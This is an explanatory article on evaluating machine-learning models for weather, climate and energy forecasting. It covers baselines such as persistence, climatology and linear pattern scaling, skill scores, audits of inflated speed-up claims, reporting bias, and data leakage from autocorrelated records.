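# Baselines and Evaluation in Machine-Learning Research on Climate and Energy

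## How papers on AI for climate measure a gain

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program fits its own rules to example data. Researchers have used it in weather and climate modelling for more than 25 years, though de Burgh-Day and Leeuwenburg (2023), in *Machine learning for numerical weather and climate modelling*, judge that it has begun to compete with conventional methods only in the last ten or so. Energy researchers use it to forecast wind and solar farm output, predict electricity demand and prices, and run heating and cooling in buildings.

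Most papers in this literature propose a new model and report a gain, such as a smaller forecast error or a lower energy bill. The gain is measured against a baseline, the method with which the authors compare their model, so the size of the gain depends on the baseline as much as on the model.

### What counts as a gain in each task

AI weather models are compared with established physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of motion and energy numerically, step by step. The best known is the Integrated Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. De Burgh-Day and Leeuwenburg consider such a model worthwhile if it is faster or more accurate than "an appropriate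 numerical model control", gives useful forecasts further ahead, or yields new physical insight.

AI weather models show a clear gain in speed. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for these models, reports that a 15-day run of the ECMWF model takes about 52 minutes on 64 large computing nodes. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, takes about a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast's grid is two and a half times coarser, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

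Climate emulators need a different measure. They are machine-learning models that reproduce the behaviour of the atmosphere, the ocean or a whole climate model with little computation. Nobody can forecast the weather of a particular day much more than two weeks ahead, so researchers cannot score a simulation of several decades day by day. They compare long-term statistics, such as the mean surface temperature or the seasonal cycle, as Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) explained in *WeatherBench*, the first version of the benchmark. The gain is mostly speed, which researchers must weigh against any loss of realism.

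Grid operators and electricity traders need forecasts of wind power, solar power, demand (load) and prices, often for the next few hours or the next day. Researchers measure a gain in these forecasts as a reduction in error, but they express it in different ways. *Neural networks in day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2020) divides the model's average error by that of a forecast that repeats the price from the same hour a week earlier. A ratio of 0.8 would mean 20% less error than repeating last week's price. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026), which deals with predicting how many customers will lose power in a storm, uses the difference between the trained model's error and that of a null model, a minimal reference prediction. A difference keeps the original units, but a ratio makes it easier to compare places of different size.

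Building control differs from the other applications because its output is a decision. Some controllers use a model of the building to repeatedly optimise future heating and cooling (model predictive control). Others learn by trial and error to maximise a reward (reinforcement learning). The gain is the energy or money saved, at equal comfort, compared with the existing rules, such as a fixed thermostat schedule. Researchers can't run the same building through the same week twice, so they have to estimate or simulate what it would have used under the old rules.

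### Training, validation and test data

A flexible model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new data. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions of it and adjust settings such as the size of a network. They use the test set only at the end, because after enough rounds of adjustment the model also becomes tailored to the validation set.

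For the first WeatherBench, whose data began in 1979, Rasp and colleagues reserved 2016 for validation and 2017 and 2018 for the final test. They advised others to validate on a long unbroken stretch of time, because one hour's weather closely resembles the next. Forty years of hourly data contain about 350,000 samples, but if a new weather situation arrives once a day, only around 15,000 of them are distinct. A random split, which assigns individual records to the training and test sets by chance, can put two o'clock in one set and three o'clock on the same afternoon in the other. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model trains on information that would not be available in real use.

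Forecasters of energy series often use tests that imitate daily use more closely. They make a forecast, reveal the actual values to the model, move the starting date forward and forecast again. The price study did this over the last 728 days of each dataset, fitting its models to a moving window of 1,456 days. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, consider this method more practical than a single fixed starting date, which gives only one forecast per series for each step ahead and may fall in an unusual period.

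### The usual baselines

The baseline that needs the least computation is persistence, the forecast that conditions will stay as they are now. Climatology is the forecast that conditions will match the long-term record for that place and date. Comparing a neural network with linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, shows whether the network's extra complexity improves its predictions. For weather, a good physics-based model is the hardest traditional baseline to beat.

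In 2020, Rasp and colleagues ran all of these and a small neural network on the same two test years. The table gives their errors for geopotential at 500 hectopascals, which is in effect the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up. Weather services commonly use this measure to check their models.

| Forecast method | Error at 3 days (m²/s²) | Error at 5 days (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology, one average for the whole record | 1,075 | 1,075 |
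| Persistence | 936 | 1,033 |
| Climatology, one average per calendar week | 816 | 816 |
| Linear regression | 693 | 783 |
| Small neural network | 626 | 757 |
| Physics-based model, grid of about 310 km | 489 | 743 |
| Physics-based model, grid of about 210 km | 268 | 463 |
| ECMWF's operational physics-based model | 154 | 334 |

Rasp and colleagues offered their neural network only as a starting point. Its error in three-day forecasts was a third smaller than persistence's and 10% smaller than linear regression's, but four times the operational model's. WeatherBench 2 reports that by 2023, GraphCast and other AI models had overtaken ECMWF's main forecast on many measures.

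One of the two climatology rows uses a single average, and the other allows for the seasons, which cuts the error by about a quarter. "Better than climatology" can therefore mean quite different gains, depending on which baseline a paper uses.

Persistence is very hard to beat on some energy series, though it looks weak in this table. Wind speed and wind power often behave much like a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable step. Persistence is the best possible forecast for a true random walk, and any model that scores better does so by chance. Hewamalage and colleagues note that improvements over persistence are often small percentages on series close to a random walk. If a paper leaves persistence out, readers cannot tell whether the complicated model has added anything.

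### Error scores and the skill score

Let $y_i$ be the observed value on occasion $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast, and $n$ the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of its square:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

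Papers often report the square root of the MSE, the root mean squared error (RMSE), because it has the same units as the data. Squaring gives large errors more weight than they have in the MAE. Suppose one forecast is wrong by 10 units in each of four hours, and another is exactly right for three hours and wrong by 40 units in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 10, but the first has an RMSE of 10 and the second an RMSE of 20.

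R-squared compares the squared errors with the spread of the observations around their own mean $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

On the R-squared scale, a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast that always gives the mean scores 0. The mean is therefore a built-in baseline, but it is a very weak one. Solar output rises every morning and falls every evening, so almost any forecast that follows the time of day will beat a constant.

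The skill score lets the author choose the baseline openly. It is one minus the model's error divided by the baseline's error:

$$S = 1-\frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Zero means no better than the baseline, 1 means a perfect forecast, and a negative score means that the baseline did better.

An example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on that choice. A model forecasts the sunlight reaching a solar farm with an RMSE of 80 watts per square metre. Over the same days climatology has an error of 160 and persistence an error of 100. A third baseline, persistence adjusted for the sun's position, has an error of 85. It takes the fraction of clear-sky sunlight that got through at the last observation and applies that fraction to the clear-sky value for the hour ahead, so it follows the sun across the sky and assumes only that the cloudiness will not change. The three skill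 scores are

$$1-\frac{80}{160}=0.50 \qquad 1-\frac{80}{100}=0.20 \qquad 1-\frac{80}{85}\approx 0.06$$

An abstract could truthfully report the same forecast as 50% better than climatology, 20% better than persistence or 6% better than sun-adjusted persistence.

Real data show a similar pattern. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the output of a small solar plant in Porto, Portugal, a day ahead for a full test year. The best model, a neural network, had an RMSE of 11.6% of the plant's capacity. By the paper's figures, that is 49% better than sun-adjusted persistence and 33% better than climatology. It is only 18% better than a linear regression on a single input, the sunlight predicted by a physics-based weather model, and 6% better than a linear regression on all 21 of the network's inputs. Khan and colleagues point out that most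 of the skill came from the weather forecast.

In the Porto results, climatology reached an R-squared of 0.52, even though it contains no information about the coming day's weather. The method with the lowest MAE ranked sixth on RMSE. The network's skill against sun-adjusted persistence is 0.49 when calculated with RMSE and 0.74 when calculated with MSE, for the same forecasts.

In Porto, unlike in the invented example, climatology beat both kinds of persistence. The persistence forecasts there had to use data from 48 hours earlier, the last complete day before the forecast was issued, and cloud cover from two days earlier is a poor guide. The hardest simple baseline to beat varies by site and forecast range. Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, therefore recommended a weighted average of climatology and persistence, with weights chosen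 to minimize its error. A year earlier, in AIP Publishing's *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019), lead author Dazhi Yang had argued more bluntly for a common standard, saying that "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible".

Papers also use the same name for different baselines. Khan and colleagues call sun-adjusted persistence "smart persistence", but in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (2022) plain "persistence" already includes that adjustment, and "smart persistence" means an average over several recent readings. In price forecasting, the mean absolute scaled error can also mislead. This measure, which *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes, divides the model's error in the test period by the error of a naive forecast in the training period. If prices are calmer in the test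 period, a model can score well without beating a naive forecast for that period.

### Reanalysis and ERA5

To score a global forecast, researchers need a record of the weather everywhere, but instruments do not cover the globe evenly. Researchers fill the gaps with reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. A weather centre produces it by running a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships and balloons.

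The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, which ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service. ECMWF describes it as hourly data on a 31 km grid, with 137 levels from the surface to 80 km, starting in January 1940. It is close to ideal for machine learning because the record is long, complete and already on the regular grid that a neural network needs, and the licence lets anyone train a model on it. Developers have trained most of the AI weather models now available on ERA5, including ECMWF's own, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, with a 14 km grid, but expects to publish the first data only towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

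Researchers usually test on ERA5 as well, using later years held back from training, and this shared test lets readers compare papers. But ERA5 is partly the output of a physics-based model, so testing on it can make models trained on it look more accurate than they are. ERA5 is also released five days behind real time, so no weather service could have used it to issue the same forecast on the day.

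Easy access has brought many people from outside meteorology into the field. De Burgh-Day and Leeuwenburg warn that data scientists with little experience evaluating weather and climate models lead some of this work, and that their evaluations can be flawed or misleading as a result. A reader who also lacks that experience can still judge much of a paper's claim by asking four questions. What was the model compared with, and was that the strongest simple method for the task and range? Which data was it tested on, and how close were those data in time and place to the training data? How was it scored, and would another common score rank the models differently? Was it used on an archive, in a simulation, or in a control room or building where someone had to act on the result?

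## Missing and weak baselines

Researchers can mishandle a baseline in four ways. They may leave it out, or choose an outdated method when a much better one exists. They may spend weeks tuning their own model but run the baseline on default settings. When they claim a gain in speed, they may run the baseline at far higher precision than their own model reaches, which makes the baseline needlessly slow.

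An outdated or untuned baseline inflates a new model's gain in accuracy because the baseline's error is the denominator of the skill score. If that error is twice as large as the best simple method's, a new model that is no more accurate than the simple method still has half the baseline's error, and so a skill score of 0.5. Running a physics-based baseline at needlessly high precision inflates a gain in speed. These models run much faster on coarser grids, so timing one on a fine grid can make it look hundreds of times slower than the task requires.

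Without a baseline, readers can't judge whether a paper's reported error is good. In *SolarBench* (2026), a set of tests for forecasting sunlight at sites around the world, persistence had a relative error one hour ahead of 0.19 in Nottingham and 0.38 in Akwatia. A neural network with an error of 0.25 would be clearly worse than persistence in Nottingham and about a third better in Akwatia. Across sites, the correlation between the deep-learning models' errors and persistence's was usually above 0.85, so a low error often just means that the site is easy to forecast.

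### Papers without a simple baseline

*Geo-physical parameter forecasting on imagery–based data sets using machine learning techniques* (Hussein, 2022) reprints a co-authored review of 66 papers that use machine learning to predict rainfall. Nearly all date from 2016 to 2020, and their forecasts range from a few minutes to a year ahead. Almost half of the papers (48.2%) include no simple baseline and only compare advanced methods, or versions of one method, with each other. And 88% give no error bars, so readers can't tell whether the best-scoring method's lead could be due to chance.

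The papers that did include a baseline used quite different ones. Those forecasting a few minutes ahead often used the previous radar image, a persistence baseline, and those making monthly forecasts sometimes used a linear regression on earlier months. Few papers used the average for the same calendar month, although that is the obvious choice for something as seasonal as rain.

Hussein and colleagues also ran the missing comparison between machine learning and simple statistical estimates. They trained five common machine-learning methods to predict monthly rainfall, humidity, evaporation, temperature and wind, and computed the simple estimates from the same training data. They used the jackknife, which repeats a calculation with part of the data left out each time, to put error bars on the differences. Machine learning never beat the simple estimates by a significant margin, and it did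 worse with most sets of inputs.

Their results for other tasks were different. Groundwater changes slowly, and every machine-learning method they tried predicted it a month ahead better than the simple baseline. For daily rainfall over the continental United States, a support vector machine (an older type of machine-learning classifier) beat the baseline in central regions but did worse than it near the edges of the map. This pattern would have been hard to guess without running the baseline.

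Where a wet season follows a dry one every year, a model can score well by learning the usual weather for each time of year, without learning anything specific to the coming week. *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasting in Bangladesh, makes the same criticism as the 66-paper review, that few studies based on weather stations report skill against climatology, so it is difficult to know whether their accuracy reflects forecasting skill or the seasons. *RainCheck* states this as a judgement of the literature and gives no new count.

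Khan and colleagues make the same criticism of solar power forecasting, where they found that researchers often compare a model only with other machine-learning models. Those models can be weak baselines. In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026), every competing model did worse than persistence one hour ahead, with skill scores between −0.17 and −0.50, while the proposed model scored +0.28. A model that scored −0.10 would also have beaten every competitor, and a paper that left out persistence could have presented it as the new best method.

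Including persistence isn't always enough either. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) tested three methods on a 100-megawatt wind plant. Persistence, the industry's standard for very short-term forecasts, had the largest error at every range. Linear regression was best up to one hour ahead. A neural network was best beyond two hours, and its lead over linear regression grew with the range. Without linear regression in the test, the network would have had the lowest error at every range, including those where linear regression is more accurate.

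Researchers have adapted transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to forecast long series of numbers. Khan and colleagues recount that a simple linear model matched or beat several of these designs on the standard tests. Later transformers regained the lead, but only after their designers changed how they present the series to the network.

It costs little to check a baseline properly. *Too Rare to Learn* (2026) describes a machine-learning emulator of the Bay of Bengal and uses persistence as its main baseline. An appendix checks that persistence "is not a straw man" by adding climatology and a blend of the two, damped persistence:

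$$\hat{y}_{\text{today}} = c + \alpha\,(y_{\text{yesterday}} - c)$$

Here $c$ is the average for the time of year and $\alpha$ is the share of yesterday's departure from that average that the forecast carries over. The formula gives persistence when $\alpha = 1$ and climatology when $\alpha = 0$. The best value on the validation data was 0.97, so the strongest blend was almost pure persistence. On 272 test periods with cyclones, the blend's skill against persistence was only 0.010, and climatology's error was nearly four times as large as persistence's. The emulator's skill against persistence ranged from 0.048 to 0.161, so it also beat the blend. A second version, which also received the cyclones' tracks as input, did worse than persistence, as the paper reports in its title, *Prescribed Cyclone Tracks Degrade a Bay of Bengal Ocean Emulator*.

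### Speed-ups over slow solvers

Emulators are mostly claimed to improve speed, and the most thorough audit of such claims comes from fluid simulation. Partial differential equations describe how fluids move by relating how a quantity such as velocity changes over time to how it varies in space. Computational scientists have spent decades developing numerical methods, or solvers, for these equations. Since about 2016, many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster.

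McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82 such articles, up to April 2023. Machine learning outperformed the standard solver in 76, underperformed in four, and had similar or mixed results in two. They then used two rules to check whether each of the 76 favorable comparisons was fair.

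Rule 1 is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many researchers generate training data with a very accurate solver, train a less accurate network, and then report how much faster the network is than the solver. But the solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that comparing a solver at low accuracy with the same solver at high accuracy could also show a speedup of orders of magnitude.

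Rule 2 is to compare with an efficient numerical method for the problem. Solvers differ enormously, and the best choice depends on the equation, whether the solution is smooth or contains shocks, and the size of the problem. Even specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest.

Of the 76 winning articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. Two more may have done so, and 14 made what McGreivy and Hakim considered a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains. Three articles gave the comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and left the comparison with a stronger one for the results section or an appendix.

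DeepONet, a widely cited neural network that learns to map the conditions of a physical problem to its solution, illustrates rule 1. One of its test problems is one-dimensional advection, in which a current carries a quantity along. Its developers timed the network against the solver that had produced the training data, which took 9 milliseconds on a grid of 100 by 100 points in space and time. McGreivy and Hakim solved the same problem to similar accuracy in 0.06 milliseconds on a laptop, using a more modern solver with only 13 grid cells. This was about ten times faster than DeepONet.

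Another well-known method, by Kochkov and colleagues, illustrates rule 2. They reported a 40- to 80-fold speed-up for two-dimensional flow at equal accuracy, but their baseline was a finite-volume solver, which adds up what flows in and out of each grid cell. A pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, is far more efficient for smooth flow in a simple box. McGreivy and Hakim found it more than 80 times faster than the finite-volume solver on a graphics processor, enough to cancel the whole reported gain.

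They re-ran ten articles against stronger baselines in this way. The table gives seven of the results.

| Machine-learning method and problem | Original claim | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Kochkov and colleagues, two-dimensional flow | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
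| Physics-informed DeepONet, one-dimensional Burgers' equation | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Brandstetter and colleagues, one-dimensional waves and Burgers' equation | much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| De Lara and Ferrer, one-dimensional Burgers' equation | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Tang and colleagues, two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

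In seven of the ten re-runs the standard solver beat the machine-learning method, and in the other three the network still did better, but by a smaller margin. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles with simple one- or two-dimensional geometries, where good solvers are easiest to find, so the ten are not a random sample. Networks may do better in complicated three-dimensional problems. But the ten include the two most cited articles in the review, which many later researchers took as evidence that the approach works.

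McGreivy and Hakim also made three recommendations, which they did not count in the 79%. Researchers should be wary of comparing a network built for one equation with general-purpose software, which gives up speed in order to handle many. This is a version of the untuned baseline. They should explain why their choice of hardware is fair. And they should report how many times someone would have to use the network before it repays the cost of building it. Let $C_{\text{data}}$ be the time needed to generate the training data, $C_{\text{train}}$ the training time, $t_B$ the time for one run of the baseline at equal accuracy, and $s$ the speed-up. The network breaks even after $N$ uses, where

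$$C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}} + N\frac{t_B}{s} = N t_B \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N = \frac{C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1-1/s)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that data and training for a neural network together take as long as 1,500 runs of the baseline. If the network is 1,000 times as fast as the baseline, it breaks even after about 1,502 uses. If it is seven times as fast, it breaks even after only slightly more, 1,750. With a speed-up of 10% it needs 16,500 uses, and if the baseline is faster it never breaks even. For a user who wants to save computing time, whether the network is faster at all therefore often matters more than how much faster it is, and a weak baseline hides whether it is faster.

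The 79% figure rests on the judgement of McGreivy and Hakim, who both advocate stronger baselines. They gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and emailed every article's authors to ask about errors. They received 15 replies, covering 23 articles. In seven replies the authors agreed and suggested improvements, in two they added information, and in six they disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their 76 verdicts and one re-run as a result.

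Researchers behind two of the criticised methods have addressed the problem in print. Kochkov's team ran a spectral baseline itself and reported that it was faster than a similar machine-learning solver. Brandstetter followed the audit with a commentary in the same journal, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). He accepts that the analysis reveals problems with fair comparison, but still considers machine-learning solvers promising and argues that the field needs stronger benchmark problems to advance.

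In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) have since run the kind of test that the two rules call for. They paired each of three problems (flow through porous rock, two-dimensional fluid flow and air pressure on the surface of a vehicle) with a solver suited to it. They varied neural network size and solver resolution, and recorded the error and the computation required for every setting. They did not count the computation needed for data and training, which favours the networks.

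On all three problems, the networks were faster when low to moderate accuracy was enough, but the solvers did better at high accuracy. More training data and larger networks brought diminishing improvements. The reasons for the speed varied. The network for porous rock saved little arithmetic, but its arithmetic suits modern chips. The network for the vehicle predicted only the surface pressure, without computing the surrounding air. Machine learning can therefore beat a strong solver, but a speed-up figure means little unless the paper states the accuracy at which it holds.

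McGreivy and Hakim excluded weather and climate from their search, so their 79% rate applies to fluid simulation up to early 2023, not to climate research as a whole. Developers of the leading AI weather models also use a much stronger baseline, the operational ECMWF model. GraphCast is far faster than that model and more accurate on many measures. Coarsening the ECMWF model's grid to save time would only make it less accurate, so on those measures the speed comparison satisfies rule 1, even though the two models use different grids. The audit is more relevant to emulators whose developers compare them only with the compute-intensive model that produced their training data.

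### Reporting bias

Weak baselines make positive results too large, and reporting bias adds to this distortion by hiding negative results. Reporting bias takes two main forms: publication bias, when researchers or journals do not publish a disappointing study, and outcome reporting bias, when a published paper leaves out or plays down disappointing results.

McGreivy and Hakim took the 400 articles that cited the paper by Kochkov and colleagues and kept the 232 whose abstracts mention a good or bad experimental result. Of these, 220 (94.8%) mention only good results, 12 mention both, and none mention only bad ones. They note that the share mentioning only good results is unusually high compared with other sciences. Abstracts naturally stress successes, though, and articles that cite a well-known success may be more optimistic than most.

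McGreivy and Hakim also found a natural experiment. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) build the equation into the training process. They are well known to be much slower than standard solvers on ordinary forward problems, in which the equation and starting conditions are given, often taking hours or days instead of seconds or minutes. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 articles that applied PINNs to fluid problems and generated their own reference data with a standard solver, so the researchers must have seen how fast the solver was. They compared these with the 76 articles that reported machine learning outperforming a standard solver.

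In the winning group, 80% of abstracts mentioned speed or the computation required relative to standard solvers, compared with 8% in the PINN group. Only 12% of the PINN articles mentioned it anywhere. Part of the gap arises because McGreivy and Hakim included an article in the winning group only if it compared speeds. That cannot explain why the other 88% of PINN articles never mention a disadvantage that their authors almost certainly knew about.

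Some of the 82 articles gave running times only for the equations on which their method did well, or highlighted only the most successful equation. Others used an unusual measure of performance that made a poor result look better. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of bias but not proof. They describe well-intentioned researchers who are looking for ways that machine learning can help, and whose careers depend on the idea that it will.

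To limit the problem, they suggest registered reports, in which a journal reviews an experiment's plan and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. They also want papers to compare each new solver with both standard numerical methods and other machine-learning methods, and to explain in a separate passage why the baselines are strong.

### ClimateBench and linear pattern scaling

In climate research, a simple method did not get a fair place in the ClimateBench comparison. Simulating a single emission pathway (a scenario of future greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions) with a full climate model can take weeks and hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing, so researchers run such models for only a few pathways and use emulators for the rest. Watson-Parris and colleagues published ClimateBench in 2022 so that developers could compare emulators on the same data.

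The data come from NorESM2-LM, a full climate model, which simulated each pathway three times from slightly different starting conditions. An emulator trains on three historical experiments and three future pathways, using the average of the three runs for each. For every grid cell, it must then predict annual mean temperature, the difference between daytime and night-time temperature, precipitation, and heavy precipitation in the years 2080 to 2100 of a fourth, intermediate pathway.

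Climate scientists have had a simple way to do this since 1990. Linear pattern scaling assumes that each place warms, or becomes wetter or drier, in fixed proportion to the global mean temperature. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, applied it in two steps. The first predicts the change in global mean temperature, $\hat{T}_t$, in year $t$ from $x_t$, all the carbon dioxide that humanity has emitted up to that year:

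$$\hat{T}_t = w\,x_t + b$$

The second predicts the local variable $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ in each grid cell $i$ from that global temperature:

$$\hat{y}_{i,t} = w_i\,\hat{T}_t + b_i$$

Ordinary linear regression supplies all the weights $w$ and intercepts $b$. As an invented example, suppose the first step gives 2 °C of global warming. If an Arctic cell has a weight of 2.5, a Southern Ocean cell has a weight of 0.6, and both intercepts are zero, the method predicts 5 °C of warming in the Arctic cell and 1.2 °C in the Southern Ocean cell.

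Watson-Parris and colleagues had tried pattern scaling on ClimateBench, and it did very well. But they followed common practice and took the global temperature from the climate model's own output for the test pathway, while the other emulators received only emissions. This gave pattern scaling an unfair advantage, so later papers left it out of the ranking and cited neural networks as the best emulators. Lütjens and colleagues removed the advantage by predicting the global temperature from emissions, as in the first formula.

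They compared pattern scaling with every emulator that had a published score, including ClimaX, a large neural network pre-trained on climate data, which other researchers then cited as the best. ClimaX has 108 million adjustable numbers, while pattern scaling has about 28,000, two for each of 13,824 grid cells. The table gives the spatial error, which is calculated by averaging the 21 test years in each cell and then comparing the emulator with the climate model. The errors are relative to the size of each variable, so they have no units.

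| Variable | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature | 0.0786 | 0.085 | Pattern scaling, by 8% |
| Precipitation | 1.87 | 2.19 | Pattern scaling, by 15% |
| Heavy precipitation | 2.25 | 2.68 | Pattern scaling, by 16% |
| Day–night temperature range | 8.02 | 6.69 | ClimaX, by 17% |

The temperature result fits what climate scientists already knew, since warming is close to proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. ClimaX's advantage on the day–night temperature range also makes sense, because aerosols strongly affect that range and ClimaX receives maps of aerosol emissions, which this form of pattern scaling does not use.

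ClimateBench also scores global averages and a combination of global and spatial errors. ClimaX did better on the global averages for both kinds of precipitation, so the claim that linear regression beats deep learning on three of four variables is true only for the spatial error. Even so, each method won six of the 12 scores overall, and linear regression has about 4,000 times fewer parameters than ClimaX, supposedly the leading method.

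### Three climate runs or fifty

The result for precipitation was surprising because it does not respond to warming in a simple linear way, so a flexible network ought to have the advantage. Lütjens and colleagues traced much of the result to noise in the benchmark.

The climate fluctuates without any change in emissions. These fluctuations, which climate scientists call internal variability, differ between runs of a climate model even under the same pathway, and some last for decades. An emulator of the average response should ignore them, because nobody can predict from emissions whether the 2080s will be a wet or a dry decade in a given region. Averaging several runs makes the effect of emissions clearer. If the fluctuations are independent, the average of $n$ runs keeps $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the noise in a single run, which is 58% for three runs and 14% for fifty. Around Greenland and Iceland,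 the three-run average in ClimateBench still had temperature fluctuations of up to 1.5 °C.

A neural network is flexible enough to fit a slow fluctuation in its training data as if emissions had caused it. It then predicts an effect that does not appear in the test pathway. A straight line cannot follow the fluctuation, so it does less harm. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If $f$ is the true response to emissions and $\hat{f}$ the emulator's estimate, the expected squared error is

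$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}-f)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{f}]-f\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat{f})$$

The first term, the squared bias, is large when a method is too rigid to follow the true response. The variance is large when the estimate changes a lot from one noisy training set to another. More runs reduce the variance of both methods, but they do not remove the bias from fitting a straight line to a curved response.

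Lütjens and colleagues first tested this explanation on an artificial climate with a known, curved response to emissions. They trained a network and a linear regression on thousands of noisy datasets. The linear regression had the lower error with two runs per dataset, but the network became more accurate at around three. The network had filtered out fast fluctuations but kept some of the slow ones, even though its designers had taken the standard precautions against fitting noise.

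For a realistic test, they used a different climate model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, which had simulated each pathway 50 times. They trained pattern scaling and the neural network from the original ClimateBench paper on the average of $n$ runs, with $n$ from 1 to 50, using 20 random selections of runs for each $n$. They trained the network 20 times on each selection because its result depended heavily on its random starting point. They always tested against the average of all 50 runs.

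When trained on three runs, pattern scaling had a lower spatial error for precipitation than the network, as in ClimateBench. The errors were equal at about six runs, and with more runs the network's was lower. With all 50, the network's error was 0.0748 mm a day, about 5% lower than pattern scaling's 0.0785. For temperature, pattern scaling had the lower error regardless of the number of runs. Its final error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the network.

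The averages depend a good deal on chance. In at least one selection of three runs, the network did better on precipitation. The ranking might have been reversed if the climate model behind ClimateBench had produced a different three runs. Lütjens and colleagues expect the same difficulty with ClimateSet, a later benchmark for the same kind of emulator, because it uses only one run per climate model.

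The 50-run comparison also has weaknesses. Lütjens and colleagues kept the network's original settings, which nobody had tuned, so a better network might narrow the gap on temperature or widen its lead on precipitation. But they stopped training when the error on the test data stopped improving, which gives the network a small advantage. They did not train ClimaX on the 50 runs, so its rank on this cleaner data is unknown. Watson-Parris, the lead author of ClimateBench, co-wrote the paper, so it is hard to dismiss the paper as an attack by outsiders.

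Pattern scaling is a hard baseline to beat for long-term averages, especially of temperature, but it has well-known limits. It can fail where aerosols have local effects, in pathways where temperatures overshoot a target and then fall, and for daily weather and abrupt changes. It also gives a single value for each place and year, so it cannot show how much the climate varies around the average. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) feeds pattern scaling's map of regional warming into a neural network, which generates the range of possible climates around it.

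## Test data that resemble the training data

A model that beats a strong baseline can still look better than it is if its test data closely resemble its training data. This can easily happen by accident with weather records because they are autocorrelated, meaning that values close together in time (temporal autocorrelation) or space (spatial autocorrelation) tend to be similar. For example, when it rains in one town, it is often raining in the next.

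Furtado, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales*, advise researchers to work out the effective sample size of such data, the number of independent records that would be equally informative. In the simplest case, each value depends only on the one before it, and neighbouring values have a correlation of $r$. For estimating an average, $N$ such values are then worth about

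$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 daily values are worth about 53.

When records are autocorrelated, a random split gives almost every test record a near neighbour in the training set. A flexible model can then score well by copying that neighbour's value, without learning what causes rain or power cuts. A forecaster has no such neighbour to copy, because tomorrow's weather has not yet been recorded at any location.

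### A rainfall model that knew only the date

*RainCheck* contains a clear example. It uses daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether the next day will be wet. The model's only inputs are the station and the date. Without information about current weather, it can usefully learn at most the usual weather for the place and season.

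They scored it with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance of rain to a randomly chosen wet day than to a randomly chosen dry one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On a random split, the date-only model scored 0.889. When they trained it on the years up to 1999 and tested it on 2005 to 2014, it scored 0.835, below climatology's 0.859. Its random-split score was also higher than the best score of any model on the later years, 0.879, even though some of those models used the previous week's rainfall.

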